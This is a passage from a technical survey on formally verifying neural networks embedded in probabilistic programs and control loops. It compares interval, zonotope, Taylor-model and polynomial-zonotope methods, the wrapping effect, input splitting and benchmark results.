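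ProbStar, an earlier tool, took 140 to 505 seconds with a setting that skips unlikely cases, though partly on different hardware. Its ranges were narrower on six of the nine networks, but it only estimates the probabilities of the sets it computes. For another property, its most thorough setting gave 0.977, outside the range [0.9801, 0.9804] that its faster setting gave.

### Classifiers fed by a generative network

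In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues treat networks as parts of a probabilistic program. The program draws random numbers z from normal distributions, a network g turns z into an image, and a second network f classifies the image. Their small programming language has random draws, affine steps and branches, but no loops.

They want to prove that f is usually stable. For two random images that differ by at most r, the outputs of f should, with high probability, differ by at most k times as much as the images do. The analysis chooses a box of values for z and proceeds as follows:

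1. Push the box through g with interval arithmetic to get a box of images.
2. Bound how fast the output of f can change anywhere in the box of images.
3. Compute the probability that two independent draws of z both fall in the original box.

If the bound from the second step is at most k and the box of images is small enough, the probability counts towards the proof. The analysis then continues with another box.

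The analysis passes only a box from g to f, so it loses information about how the pixels of an image vary together. Mangal and colleagues chose boxes for g because the probability of a box under a normal distribution is simple to compute, while that of a general convex set is hard. A single linear condition avoids this difficulty, because a weighted sum of independent normal draws is itself normal. But a program with several guards needs the probability that all the conditions hold together, which is the probability of a polytope and again hard to compute.

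The boxes quickly became uninformative. In the tests, z consisted of 100 numbers, and each box let each number vary by 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in either direction. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the bound on the rate of change was between 10.7 and 17.5 for the smallest boxes. For both larger sizes it was always 115.4, because the intervals for g's output already covered every possible image. For a large classifier of colour photographs, all the bounds exceeded 5 × 10¹⁴.

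Even the largest of these boxes has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, because each of the 100 numbers has a probability below 0.08 of falling within its range. In practice, the probabilities of such boxes could never add up to a high total. Mangal and colleagues present their analysis as a building block and leave open how to choose boxes well.

### What existing tools combine

Recent work on random inputs mostly studies the network alone. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) use sampling to pass p-boxes through a network because the earlier guaranteed method gives overly cautious bounds. Li and colleagues' method, mentioned at the start, also covers only the network.

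In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) compute approximate distributions instead of sound bounds. In one example, they record only whether each value is negative, zero or positive. To convert these signs back to numbers, they spread the probability evenly over all numbers with the right sign. The result is an average case, which can be too high or too low, as with a uniform distribution for e2.

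A verifier for the full-scale example program would need to handle random draws and general program code, and to track how the network's output relates to its input. Each tool described so far lacks at least one of these abilities.

| Tool | Random draws | Program around the network | Relation between network input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuBPI | Yes, including conditioning | Branches and recursion | Exact if the network is small enough to write as branches; no summaries |
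| Weighted zonotopes of Goubault and colleagues | Yes, including uncertain distributions | Linear conditions on the outputs | Zonotopes |
| Analysis by Mangal and colleagues | Yes, normal draws | Affine steps and branches, no loops | Boxes for values, plus a bound on the rate of change |
| Crab with a network analyser, by Christakis and colleagues | No | General code with loops | Intervals in the published tests |

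## Repeated calls: how the loss grows in loops

Many programs call a network again and again, each time on a state that its earlier outputs helped to produce. If a verifier computes too wide a range in one pass through the loop, the next pass starts from that range and widens it further. To see how quickly this can happen, suppose the example program repeats its subtraction and stores the result in x:

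```
x ~ uniform(-1, 1)
repeat
  x := f(x) - x
```

After the first pass, x equals the original program's d, which lies in [0, 0.5]. The network returns every number in that range unchanged, so the second pass sets x to 0, and it stays 0 after that.

| Passes | Box | Zonotope (DeepZ) | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1.5, 2] | [−0.375, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | [−2.5, 3.5] | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | [−4, 6] | 0 | 0 |
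| 4 | [−6.5, 10] | 0 | 0 |

After ten passes the box is [−116.5, 188]. In every pass, interval arithmetic finds the exact range of f(x) over the interval assumed for x, so a more precise analysis of the network would not slow the growth. The zonotope is slightly too wide after the first pass, but the hidden unit is stable over [−0.375, 0.5], so the verifier can then replace f(x) with x, and the subtraction gives exactly 0.

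Wide ranges also make the network itself harder to bound, because more units become unstable. If the verifier returned an interval in the first pass and switched to zonotopes in the second, it would start the second pass from [−1.5, 2], where the hidden unit is unstable, and get [−0.71, 1] instead of 0.

### The wrapping effect

A loop can also lose relations between passes without any network. Suppose a program holds a point in the plane and rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin in each pass. If the point starts somewhere in a square, its possible positions after one pass form a tilted square. The smallest upright box around the tilted square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. The next pass rotates the whole box, including the corners that the point can't reach, so the box around the result is larger still. After eight passes the point is back where it started, but the box is 16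 times as wide as the original square.

This growth is called the wrapping effect. It occurs when a verifier encloses the reachable states in a simpler shape after each pass and starts the next pass from that shape. A zonotope avoids it here because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope.

Trapiello and colleagues give an example in which the loss comes from a value that the program uses twice. Controllers often update their output less frequently than the state changes, so the same output acts for several steps. In the example, the output u stays fixed for two steps:

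- x(1) = −x(0) + u
- x(2) = −x(1) + u

Both x(0) and u lie in [−1, 1] and are unrelated. With plain sets, x(1) lies in [−2, 2] and x(2) in [−3, 3]. With shared symbols, x(2) = x(0) − u + u, so u cancels and x(2) lies in [−1, 1]. If u stayed fixed for ten steps, plain sets would give [−11, 11] for x(10), while the true range would still be [−1, 1].

In a loop, a verifier therefore has to preserve the relations between the network's output and its input, between state variables from one pass to the next, and between repeated uses of an output. Existing tools often preserve only some of these. Trapiello and colleagues point to one method that accounts for the interaction between network and system within a step but loses the dependencies between steps.

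### Evidence from control systems

Most measurements of these losses come from control engineering, where a network reads the state of a physical system, such as a car or a pendulum, and returns a steering or braking command. In discrete time, this is a program loop of the form x := g(x, f(x), w), where x is the state, f is the network, g describes the physical system (called the plant) and w is a disturbance.

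The disturbance corresponds to a fresh random draw and, like any new draw, needs its own symbol in every pass. Suppose the loop above also adds noise:

```
repeat
  w ~ uniform(-1, 1)
  x := f(x) - x + 0.1*w
```

After the first pass, the zonotope for x is 0.0625 − 0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e2 + 0.1·w1, where w1 is the first draw of w. The hidden unit is stable over this zonotope's range, [−0.475, 0.6], so from the second pass on, x is 0.1 times the latest draw and lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. With boxes, the range grows without limit because each subtraction adds the width of f(x) to that of x, and the noise adds another 0.2.

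The control experiments bound every possible run and ignore how likely each disturbance is, so they provide no evidence about probabilities. Their loops also rarely contain guards, and the controllers usually steer different starting states towards the same target, which shrinks the true ranges over time, whereas a program loop may not shrink them. Many of the plants also move in continuous time, so the verifier must bound the solution of a differential equation between network calls, which an ordinary program does not require.

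### Interval analysis that keeps the interaction

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show with a small linear system that even a verifier that stores only boxes can benefit from the link. The state variables x1 and x2 change at these rates:

- x1 changes at the rate −2·x1 + x2;
- x2 changes at the rate x1 − 2·x2 + u.

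The controller is a linear formula, u = −3·x1 − 3·x2, in place of a network. The task is to find an invariant box, which no run can leave once inside. Let the box be the set of states with x1 between −r1 and r1 and x2 between −r2 and r2. It is invariant if the state never moves outwards at an edge. On the edge x1 = r1, the rate of change of x1 is at most −2·r1 + r2, so r1/r2 must be at least 1/2. On the edge x2 = r2, the condition depends on the information the verifier has about u.

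| What the verifier knows about u | Highest rate of x2 on the edge x2 = r2 | Ratios r1/r2 it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Its range over the whole box | 4·r1 + r2 | None |
| Its range on that edge | 4·r1 − 5·r2 | 1/2 to 5/4 |
| Its formula in terms of x1 and x2 | 2·r1 − 5·r2 | 1/2 to 5/2 |

The first method allows the controller to respond to a state at the top of the box with the output for a state at the bottom. It finds no invariant box, although the system is stable both with this controller and without one. The second method, which Jafarpour and colleagues call interconnection-based, computes a separate output range for each edge. It still treats the x1 in the plant and the −3·x1 in the controller as unrelated, so their largest effects add up to 4·r1. The third, interaction-based method first combines the two terms into −2·x1, as a relational verifier cancels x in y − x.

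With a network and a non-linear plant, there is no single formula to simplify. Jafarpour and colleagues replace the network with linear lower and upper bounds from CROWN and describe the plant with bounds on its Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives that records how strongly each variable affects each rate of change. They compute a lower bound as follows:

1. Evaluate the plant at the lowest corner of the box, where every state variable, output and disturbance has its smallest value.
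2. Bound the change between this corner and any other point using the lower bounds on the derivatives. This is sound because no variable can be smaller than it is at the corner.
3. Replace the network's output with its lower line where the derivative's bound is positive, and with its upper line where it is negative.
4. Add up the coefficients of each state variable.
5. Insert the ends of the intervals.

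Terms from the plant and the controller can cancel in step 4, before any state variable becomes an interval. For the line d := y − x, the derivatives are exactly 1 and −1, so the procedure gives the same bounds as the DeepPoly-style summary, 0 and 0.25 − 0.25x.

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the interaction-based bounds are never wider than the interconnection-based ones for linear plants, but they can be wider for non-linear plants. In a test with a bicycle model, the interaction-based method was more accurate over short periods but became less accurate over longer ones, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to looser Jacobian bounds. Intersecting the bounds from both methods worked better than using either method alone, and a refined version that varies one variable at a time improved the Jacobian bounds with little extra computation.

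On a linear plant whose controller has 15 hidden units, the interaction-based method took 1.8 seconds to enclose the final states in an area of 0.0099. The three competing methods, in their slower settings, took 2.2 to 3.7 seconds and gave areas of 0.010 to 0.088. All three also divided the starting states into smaller pieces.

The results on existing benchmarks were more mixed. The interconnection-based method took 0.40 seconds to prove that a car keeps a safe distance from the one in front, compared with 1.39 seconds for POLAR (an earlier version of POLAR-Express) and 0.26 for JuliaReach. For a docking spacecraft, it took 0.24 seconds and POLAR took 43.7. On TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring, Jafarpour and colleagues needed both of their methods and took 5.6 seconds, while POLAR took 0.14. They could not prove the other specifications in the same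 benchmark collection because the error built up too much over the long periods.

Intervals have the clearest advantage when there are many variables. Jafarpour and colleagues tested a line of vehicles in which a network steers the first vehicle. Each of the others uses a fixed formula to follow the one ahead. The table gives the running times in seconds.

| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
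|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46.4 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach even had an easier task, without disturbances or limits on acceleration. The interaction-based bounds were tighter than the interconnection-based ones. But the network stays the same size throughout, so the test shows how the methods scale with the size of the program state, not of the network.

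In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) use the same kind of analysis for a network that approximates the real controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every moment. They first bound the states the system can reach under the network, then add a margin for the difference between the two controllers. The margin depends on the rate c at which two nearby runs drift apart, or approach each other if c is negative. If c is constant and the controllers' difference alone could push the runs apart at a speed of at most m, the margin after time t is m·(exp(c·t) − 1)/c. The same small error can therefore matter much more in some loops than in others. For c = −1 the margin never exceeds m, but for c = 1 it reaches about 147·m at t = 5.

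### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Verifiers for differential equations often describe a state by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in variables between −1 and 1 plus an error interval. Network verifiers often use zonotopes. If a tool converts both to boxes at every network call, it loses all relations between the state variables in each control cycle. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) presents a conversion that keeps many of these relations.

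It uses a restricted form of zonotope that they call structured. For n variables, a structured zonotope has n symbols that all the variables can share and one private symbol for each variable. To convert a Taylor model, the verifier keeps the constant and linear terms as they are, bounds the remaining terms with interval arithmetic and covers the result, together with the error interval, with the private symbols. In their example, a state has two components:

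- 1.7 − 0.5·s1 + 0.4·s2 + 0.6·s1²
- 1.2 + 0.3·s1 + 0.8·s2 + 0.6·s2²

Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 plus or minus 0.3. The structured zonotope is therefore

- 2 − 0.5·s1 + 0.4·s2 + 0.3·s3
- 1.5 + 0.3·s1 + 0.8·s2 + 0.3·s4

The conversion back to a Taylor model is exact, because the private symbols s3 and s4 simply become error intervals.

At each network call, the verifier converts the state to a structured zonotope, runs DeepZ's analysis of the network, reduces the output to a structured zonotope and converts that to a Taylor model. It keeps the original Taylor model of the state and adds the new outputs to it. The analysis of the plant can therefore still use the nonlinear terms that the zonotope could not express, and only the analysis of the network lacks them.

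Schilling and colleagues built this method into JuliaReach and tested it on a unicycle that has to reach a small target region after 10 seconds. The controller has 500 hidden units, and the loop calls it 50 times. Starting from the whole initial set, the tool proved three of the four conditions and narrowly missed the fourth. It proved all four in 93 seconds when the initial set was divided into 24 pieces. Sherlock, which approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs, didn't need to divide the set but took 526 seconds, partly because it repeats its analysis for each of the network's two outputs. A third tool, NNV, loses many dependencies when it passes sets between its two analyses. Its bounds widened quickly, and it ran out of memory before finishing.

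On TORA, however, Sherlock was faster. It took 30 seconds, while JuliaReach had to split the initial set into many parts and took 2,040. JuliaReach was still the first tool to analyse every problem in the 2021 edition of the annual competition for such systems.

Schilling and colleagues conclude that their approach can "preserve most dependencies between the control cycles". Trapiello and colleagues object that an interface of this kind still cuts the link between the network's inputs and outputs. Schilling and colleagues' published algorithm supports the objection, because it gives the outputs their own variables when it adds them to the state. For a network with one output, the returned zonotope is an interval, so x would not cancel in the example's y − x.

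The two statements are compatible. The conversion preserves relations among the state variables from one cycle to the next, which limits the wrapping effect, but it loses the relation between a new output and the state that produced it. The lost relation would let the controller's correction cancel part of the error it responds to.

### Symbols that last for the whole loop

Trapiello and colleagues keep both relations by using the same named symbols in the plant and the network throughout the loop. They tested this on 12 problems adapted from the same 2021 competition and decided 11 of them without dividing the initial set, proving that some of the systems are safe and that others violate their specifications.

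TORA took 1.5 seconds for 20,000 steps, but its network ran only 20 times. The simulation covers 20 seconds in steps of a thousandth of a second, and the controller updates its output once per second, so each output lasted 1,000 steps. The result shows how well shared symbols handle a repeated value, as in the example with x(1) and x(2), but gives less information about a program that calls its network in every pass. The unicycle is somewhat closer to that case, with a network call in each of its 50 steps, and its proof took 0.37 seconds.

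On TORA, Schilling and colleagues needed 2,040 seconds and many pieces for the same controller. Both teams enclose an unstable ReLU in the same strip, so the preserved link between input and output may account for much of the difference. But Trapiello and colleagues analysed a discrete-time version, so their verifier didn't have to handle the differential equation, and neither team tested its method with and without the link.

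The one failure was a double pendulum whose four state variables could each start anywhere in [1, 1.3]. The approximation errors accumulated until the verifier could neither prove the specification nor show a violation. The verifier had no difficulty with the same pendulum when the initial set was smaller and the specification was different. Preserving symbols therefore does not stop individual approximation errors from adding up. Trapiello and colleagues resolved this case only by splitting the initial set, which the next section describes.

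### Order reduction and early draws

Every pass adds symbols for new draws, unstable ReLUs and non-linear operations, so a long loop depends on order reduction to keep the computation per pass from growing. Trapiello and colleagues limit the number of symbols in a zonotope, to 200 in their tests. When a zonotope exceeds the limit, their method keeps the symbols that currently affect the state most and merges the rest into new, independent ones.

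In a loop that gradually shrinks old values, the merged symbols tend to be those of early draws. Suppose the program draws x from [0, 1] and then repeats x := 0.5·f(x) + 0.1·w with a fresh w in each pass. The hidden unit is always stable here, so f(x) = x, and after three passes

x = 0.0625 + 0.0625·e1 + 0.025·w1 + 0.05·w2 + 0.1·w3

where e1 stands for the initial draw. With a limit of three symbols, the verifier keeps e1 and w3 and merges w1 and w2:

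x = 0.0625 + 0.0625·e1 + 0.1·w3 + 0.075·e2

The range of x is still [−0.175, 0.3], so the loss doesn't show in the range. But the program can no longer use the distributions of w1 and w2. The true probability that x exceeds 0.25 is about 0.002, because all four draws have to be high at once. After the reduction, the verifier must assume that e2 is always 1, and its upper bound is 0.05, 24 times the true probability.

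Any other variable that still contains w1 or w2 also loses its correlation with x. If the program had stored the first draw in a log and later subtracted its contribution from x, the contribution would not cancel. A symbol's current weight therefore doesn't reliably show how important it is, because later code can make a small contribution matter again.

A verifier can protect chosen symbols from reduction. Trapiello and colleagues do this for the initial state in the version of their method that divides the initial set, because that version uses each initial variable's effect on the result. A verifier could protect a probabilistic program's draws in the same way, but a loop with one draw per pass would then add a symbol on every pass. The trade-off is between slower passes and looser probabilities, and none of these control experiments measures it.

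### Loops without a fixed limit

If a loop can run any number of times, the verifier cannot analyse the passes one by one. It needs an invariant, a set of states such that any pass starting in the set also ends in it. The usual method in abstract interpretation joins the states before and after each pass until the result stops growing. It often also needs widening, which enlarges the set further so that the process ends. The result must cover all the intermediate states, so it can be very loose.

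The analysis can also run without joins and check after each pass whether the new set lies inside the previous one. If it does, the values stay in that set on every later pass. In the loop with x := f(x) − x + 0.1·w, the zonotope gives [−0.1, 0.1] after both the second and third passes, so the check succeeds and x stays in this range from then on. The check fails for every box, because interval arithmetic makes every range wider.

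Checking inclusion is simple for boxes but hard for zonotopes. Müller and colleagues report that the exact check is co-NP-complete and that even an approximate one becomes impractical above about 50 dimensions. For DeepPoly-style bounds, the verifier would first have to eliminate the inputs, which is also co-NP-hard. Their own domain, the CH-Zonotope, makes the check fast by restricting the outer set. Like a structured zonotope, it has as many shared symbols as variables and one private symbol for each variable. It also requires the directions of the shared symbols to be independent, so the verifier can express any other direction in terms of them.

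For example, suppose an outer set has x1 = e1 + 0.2·e2 and x2 = e1 − 0.2·e2, and an inner set has x1 = 0.7·e3 + 0.1·e4 and x2 = 0.7·e3 − 0.05·e4. The effect of e3 on the two variables equals 0.7 times that of e1. The effect of e4 equals 0.025 times that of e1 plus 0.375 times that of e2. These coefficients add up to 0.725 for e1 and 0.375 for e2, both at most 1, so the inner set lies inside the outer one. For p variables and k symbols, the check takes time proportional to p²·(p + k). It can miss an inclusion but never reports a false one.

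To bring a set into this form, the verifier chooses p independent directions, expresses all the old symbols in terms of them, and adds up the absolute weights. Müller and colleagues call this form of order reduction error consolidation. It merges all the old symbols into new ones, so it also cuts the links to earlier draws.

They developed the domain for networks that apply the same layer until the result settles. In a small example, iterating without joins proves the classification, but joining the passes leaves it open because the output range then contains 0. Their tool, Craft, was about 100 times as fast as earlier verifiers for such networks and handled networks about 10 times as large. But the method assumes the loop converges to a single result for each input. A loop with fresh draws does not converge, so its verifier can use the inclusion check but not the steps Craft takes afterward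 to tighten the set.

An invariant bounds x but does not record which draws produced its value. Sometimes one more pass restores this information. If x lies in [−0.1, 0.1] in the noisy loop, the next pass sets it to exactly 0.1·w, so the probability that x exceeds 0.05 is 0.25. This works because the loop discards all older values, but only if the decision to stop does not depend on w.

### Current tools for neural control loops

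The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares verifiers on control systems with neural networks. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe an edition with five tools and 12 benchmarks. The tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. On two benchmarks, a single pendulum and an attitude controller, immrax got different results from the others because it modelled the problems differently. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the next edition used the same benchmarks with four tools, without NNV. The organisers do not rank the tools, which differ in how they connect the network to the plant:

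| Tool | Description of the network's output | Analysis of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of symbols | Its own methods for linear and non-linear systems |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs | Taylor models from Flow*, combined symbolically with the linear bounds |
| immrax | Linear bounds from CROWN | Intervals, as in Jafarpour and colleagues' work, or polytopes |
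| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models, with Schilling and colleagues' conversion |

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN and uses Flow* for the plant. These two tools did badly together in the POLAR-Express comparison, where only output ranges passed between them. CROWN-Reach substitutes the linear bounds into the Taylor models instead, so the network's output keeps its dependence on the state. It also splits the initial set and runs partly on graphics processors, so its results would not show how much keeping that dependence helps on its own.

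immrax does not yet support controllers that hold an output between updates. It treats the network as responding continuously, which is a different system from the one in the benchmark, and a program that stores an output and uses it over several passes would run into the same limitation.

VerticalCAS, in which an aircraft avoids another by climbing or descending, is the benchmark that most resembles a program with branches and random draws. Every second, one of nine networks scores nine possible instructions to the pilot, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The previous instruction determines which network runs. If the new instruction is "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations. A verifier has to account for the possible networks, instructions and accelerations on every pass through the loop, while the altitude and climb rate depend on all the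 earlier choices. The benchmark does not assign probabilities to the pilot's choices. A probabilistic program would, and its verifier would also have to bound the probability of each sequence of choices.

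## Splitting the input and using curved bounds

A verifier can also divide the input range into pieces and analyse each one separately. Within a small piece, x hardly varies, so even a box cannot pair it with a badly wrong value of y. With enough pieces, plain intervals can do nearly as well as relational domains on the example program, which has one random draw, but this quickly becomes less true as the number of draws grows.

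### The warning on a divided input

The table shows bounds on the probability of the warning, whose true value is 0.125, when [−1, 1] is divided into equal pieces. The first method computes an interval for d on each piece and checks whether the warning is certain, possible or impossible there. The other two methods keep x as a random draw within each piece.

| Equal pieces | Interval for d | Draw x and interval for y | Draw x and zonotope for y |
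|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0.125, 0.875] | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0.125, 0.75] | [0, 0.25] |
| 4 | [0, 1] | [0.125, 0.5] | 0.125 |
| 8 | [0, 0.125] | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 16 | [0.0625, 0.125] | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Intervals for d give no improvement until the input is split into eight pieces, because of the draws that never cause a warning. For x at or above −0.5 the program always computes d = 0, but on a piece of width w the subtraction rule gives [−w, w]. The verifier cannot rule out a warning on such a piece until w is at most 0.25. With eight pieces, only [−1, −0.75] remains undecided. Its range for d is [0.25, 0.5], and since a difference of exactly 0.25 raises no warning, the lower bound stays at 0.

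With two pieces, the zonotope for [−1, 0] gives d = −0.5x − 0.125 + 0.125·e2. This can exceed 0.25 only for x below −0.5, which has probability 0.25. On [0, 1] the unit is stable and d is 0. With four pieces, one cut falls at −0.5, where the unit bends, so on every piece the unit is stable and d is an exact linear function of x. A cut elsewhere would have left one piece with an unstable unit and a small error.

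Using equal pieces also puts intervals at a disadvantage. If the verifier halves only the pieces it has not yet decided, intervals for d need 15 pieces to bring the gap between the two bounds below 0.001, compared with 1,024 equal pieces.

The threshold matters more. Suppose the program warned at d > 0.01, which has probability 0.245. With 100 equal pieces, intervals for d bound this probability within [0.24, 1], because the interval for every piece above −0.5 still includes values greater than 0.01. With 200 pieces, the bounds tighten to [0.24, 0.245]. Zonotopes give the exact probability with the same four pieces as before.

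Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, prove that the objection is right in the limit. The events they consider can combine a network's input and output, so the warning is one of them. Their algorithm keeps a list of undecided boxes, bounds the event on the most probable ones, uses the decided boxes to tighten the lower or upper bound, and splits the rest. The two bounds converge to the true probability even if all the bounding is done with interval arithmetic, provided that the deciding quantity equals its threshold with probability 0. A branch on d > 0 violates this condition, since d is exactly 0 for three quarters of the draws. Boetius and colleagues suggest moving the threshold slightly. This restores convergence but may require many pieces, as with the threshold of 0.01.

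### How the number of pieces grows

Suppose the program draws n independent values, calls f on each, and compares the average of the n differences with its thresholds. If every draw is at least −0.5, the average is 0, but intervals still give [−w, w]. Using eight pieces per draw therefore produces 8ⁿ boxes, which is 32,768 for five draws and more than a billion for ten. Splitting only undecided boxes does not avoid this, because larger boxes are undecided almost everywhere, including far from any real warning.

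The gap between intervals and zonotopes is wider for the alarm. Intervals need four pieces per draw to rule out the alarm, or about a million boxes for ten draws. A zonotope rules it out for any number of draws without splitting, since each difference is at most 0.5. Computing an exact probability for the warning with zonotopes still requires 4ⁿ equal pieces, so a relational domain only slows the growth. No known method removes the growth in general, because, as Boetius and colleagues point out, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

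They tested their own algorithm, which bounds each box with CROWN, by asking whether small networks that predict income treat men and women similarly. The networks used one to eight facts about each person. All the facts take discrete values, so a program can also try every combination. Four facts have 38,000 possible combinations of values, and eight have 2.4 billion. Trying every combination was faster for up to three facts. The algorithm solved the problems with up to seven facts in under 30 minutes and exceeded its one-hour limit at eight. With four facts, it took about as long on a network of 10,000 units as on one of 10, although the larger networks predicted no better and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

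Splitting also gives bounds early, though they tighten slowly. For one aircraft network with five inputs, the true rate of unsafe outputs was 1.43 percent. The bounds on this rate were 0.17 and 2.92 percent after ten seconds, 0.61 and 2.26 percent after a minute, and 1.12 and 1.75 percent after an hour. An earlier algorithm took almost nine hours to compute the exact rate.

Intervals with splitting remain the better choice for a program with one or two draws and thresholds well away from values the program often produces. They need no shared symbols between tools, and a graphics processor can analyse many boxes at once. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), this makes tens of thousands of boxes feasible even with linear bounds. Intervals can also help choose where to split. Boetius and colleagues' fastest splitting rule tries each possible cut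 with interval arithmetic, picks the most promising one, and only then runs CROWN on the new boxes.

### Choosing where to cut

Poorly chosen cuts can waste most of the computation. If the example program added a second draw v with a tiny weight, as in d := y − x + 0.001·v, a grid would divide v as finely as x for almost no gain. Preserving symbols makes this easy to detect, because the weight of each input's symbol in the final expression measures that input's influence.

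Trapiello and colleagues build a splitting method on this observation. The verifier runs the whole loop once with zonotopes and separates the symbols in the result into those from the initial state and those that stand for approximation errors. For each initial-state symbol, it divides the size of the symbol's effect on the result by the size of its effect on the starting state. It then halves the range of the symbol with the largest ratio and repeats the analysis on both halves. The verifier can stop splitting if the total effect of the error symbols is already small and the property still fails, because more splits will hardly help.

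In the example, the zonotope for d starts with a weight of 0.1875 on its error symbol. Halving the range of x reduces the weight to 0.125 on [−1, 0] and to 0 on [0, 1]. Halving [−1, 0] removes the remaining error, so three pieces suffice.

This method proved the specification for the double pendulum, which the unsplit analysis had failed to do. It took 5.12 seconds and made 19 cuts, which produced 20 sets of starting states. A grid that divided each of the four state variables into three would have 81 sets.

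A smaller test on a network that models a robot arm shows how rare good sequences of cuts can be. The method used 8 cuts to prove that one output stays below 1.2. Trapiello and colleagues compared this with all of the roughly 366,000 possible sequences of 8 cuts, and only 0.09 percent of them proved the property. No sequence of fewer than 7 cuts did. But the network has two inputs and five hidden units, and the influence of a symbol is only a linear estimate.

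For probabilities, the most useful cuts follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. To locate it, Li and colleagues run the network on random points from the most probable undecided region and keep mainly those whose outputs lie near the safety threshold. They then fit a regression tree, a sequence of cuts that separates high outputs from low ones, and use CROWN to check each resulting box. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so the final bounds remain sound.

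On nine aircraft networks with five inputs, this took 47 to 386 seconds and left between 0.015 and 0.076 of the probability undecided. A basic version of Boetius and colleagues' older algorithm, which always cuts the longest side, did not finish within its two-hour limit on any of them. Boetius and colleagues recommend a better splitting rule, so the comparison understates how well their algorithm can perform. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' method left 0.08 to 0.65 undecided, depending on the network and the property. At the upper end, the bounds give very little information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inputs remains a problem in the worst case.

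A verifier can also split the network's units instead of its inputs. In the example, this takes only two cases, wherever the bend lies. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this to random inputs. It keeps linear bounds on every unit in terms of the draws, so each case becomes a set of linear conditions on the draws. In the paper's tests, the method beat earlier ones when the network had a medium or large number of inputs. The hard part becomes the last step, computing the probability that all these conditions hold together. The paper allows random sampling there, which gives an estimate instead of a guarantee.

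In a loop, a verifier can also split later states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that can split the starting states, the states at any later step, or the ranges of individual units. With a limit of 96 pieces on two control problems, allowing splits at later steps made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting states, and took 25 and 15 percent longer.

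### Polynomials in place of straight lines

Splitting approximates a nonlinear relation with many short linear pieces. Taylor models instead use polynomials, which can represent curves directly. Like zonotopes, they are relational, so if the polynomials for x and y contain the same symbols, their matching terms cancel in y − x.

A polynomial zonotope also writes each variable as a polynomial in shared symbols, but covers the remaining error with an ordinary zonotope instead of separate intervals. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example with two variables:

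- 4 + 2·a1 + a2 + 2·a1³·a2 + b1
- 4 + 2·a2 + 2·a1³·a2

All the symbols lie between −1 and 1. The symbols a1 and a2 may appear in products and powers, while b1 stands for an error and appears only on its own. Several variables can share an error symbol, so errors can cancel too. Kochdumper and colleagues credit this with preventing the rapid growth of error intervals they observed in Taylor models.

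Trapiello and colleagues' symbolic polynotopes are similar, except that every symbol has a permanent name, as in their symbolic zonotopes, and error symbols may also appear in products. They enclose an unstable ReLU between two parallel parabolas. If u is at least as large as |l| and at most twice as large, the rule is

max(0, z) = z²/(2u) + z/2 + u/16 + (u/16)·e_new

If |l| is larger than u but at most twice as large, |l| replaces u throughout. The rule is sound because the ReLU exceeds z²/(2u) + z/2 by |z|/2 − z²/(2u) on both sides of 0, and this gap stays between 0 and u/8. The new error symbol has at most 3/8 of the weight it has in the best straight strip, and a quarter if u = |l|.

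The example falls outside the stated range, since u = 1.5 is three times |l| = 0.5. The formula is still sound there, but it only halves the error, from 0.1875 to about 0.094. After the subtraction it gives, with rounded constants,

d = x²/3 − x/6 − 0.073 + 0.094·e2

The verifier takes the worst value of e2 for each x, solves two quadratic equations, and bounds the probability of the warning by [0.052, 0.192]. The unsplit zonotope gave [0, 0.5]. With two pieces, the parabolas give [0.095, 0.125] and the zonotope gives [0, 0.25]. With four pieces, both are exact, so the curved bounds help most when splitting takes a lot of computation.

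### The price of curvature

Squaring an expression increases its number of terms. In Trapiello and colleagues' example, a unit receives 0.5 − 0.5·s1 + s1·s2, which has two terms besides the constant, and its output has six, including s1²·s2². An expression with 100 terms can gain 5,050 more from one squaring, and the highest power doubles with each layer. Verifiers therefore have to merge terms by order reduction, which loses part of the relation, or use parabolas only in some layers. On the aircraft networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used curved approximations in the first two layers and straight ones in the rest.

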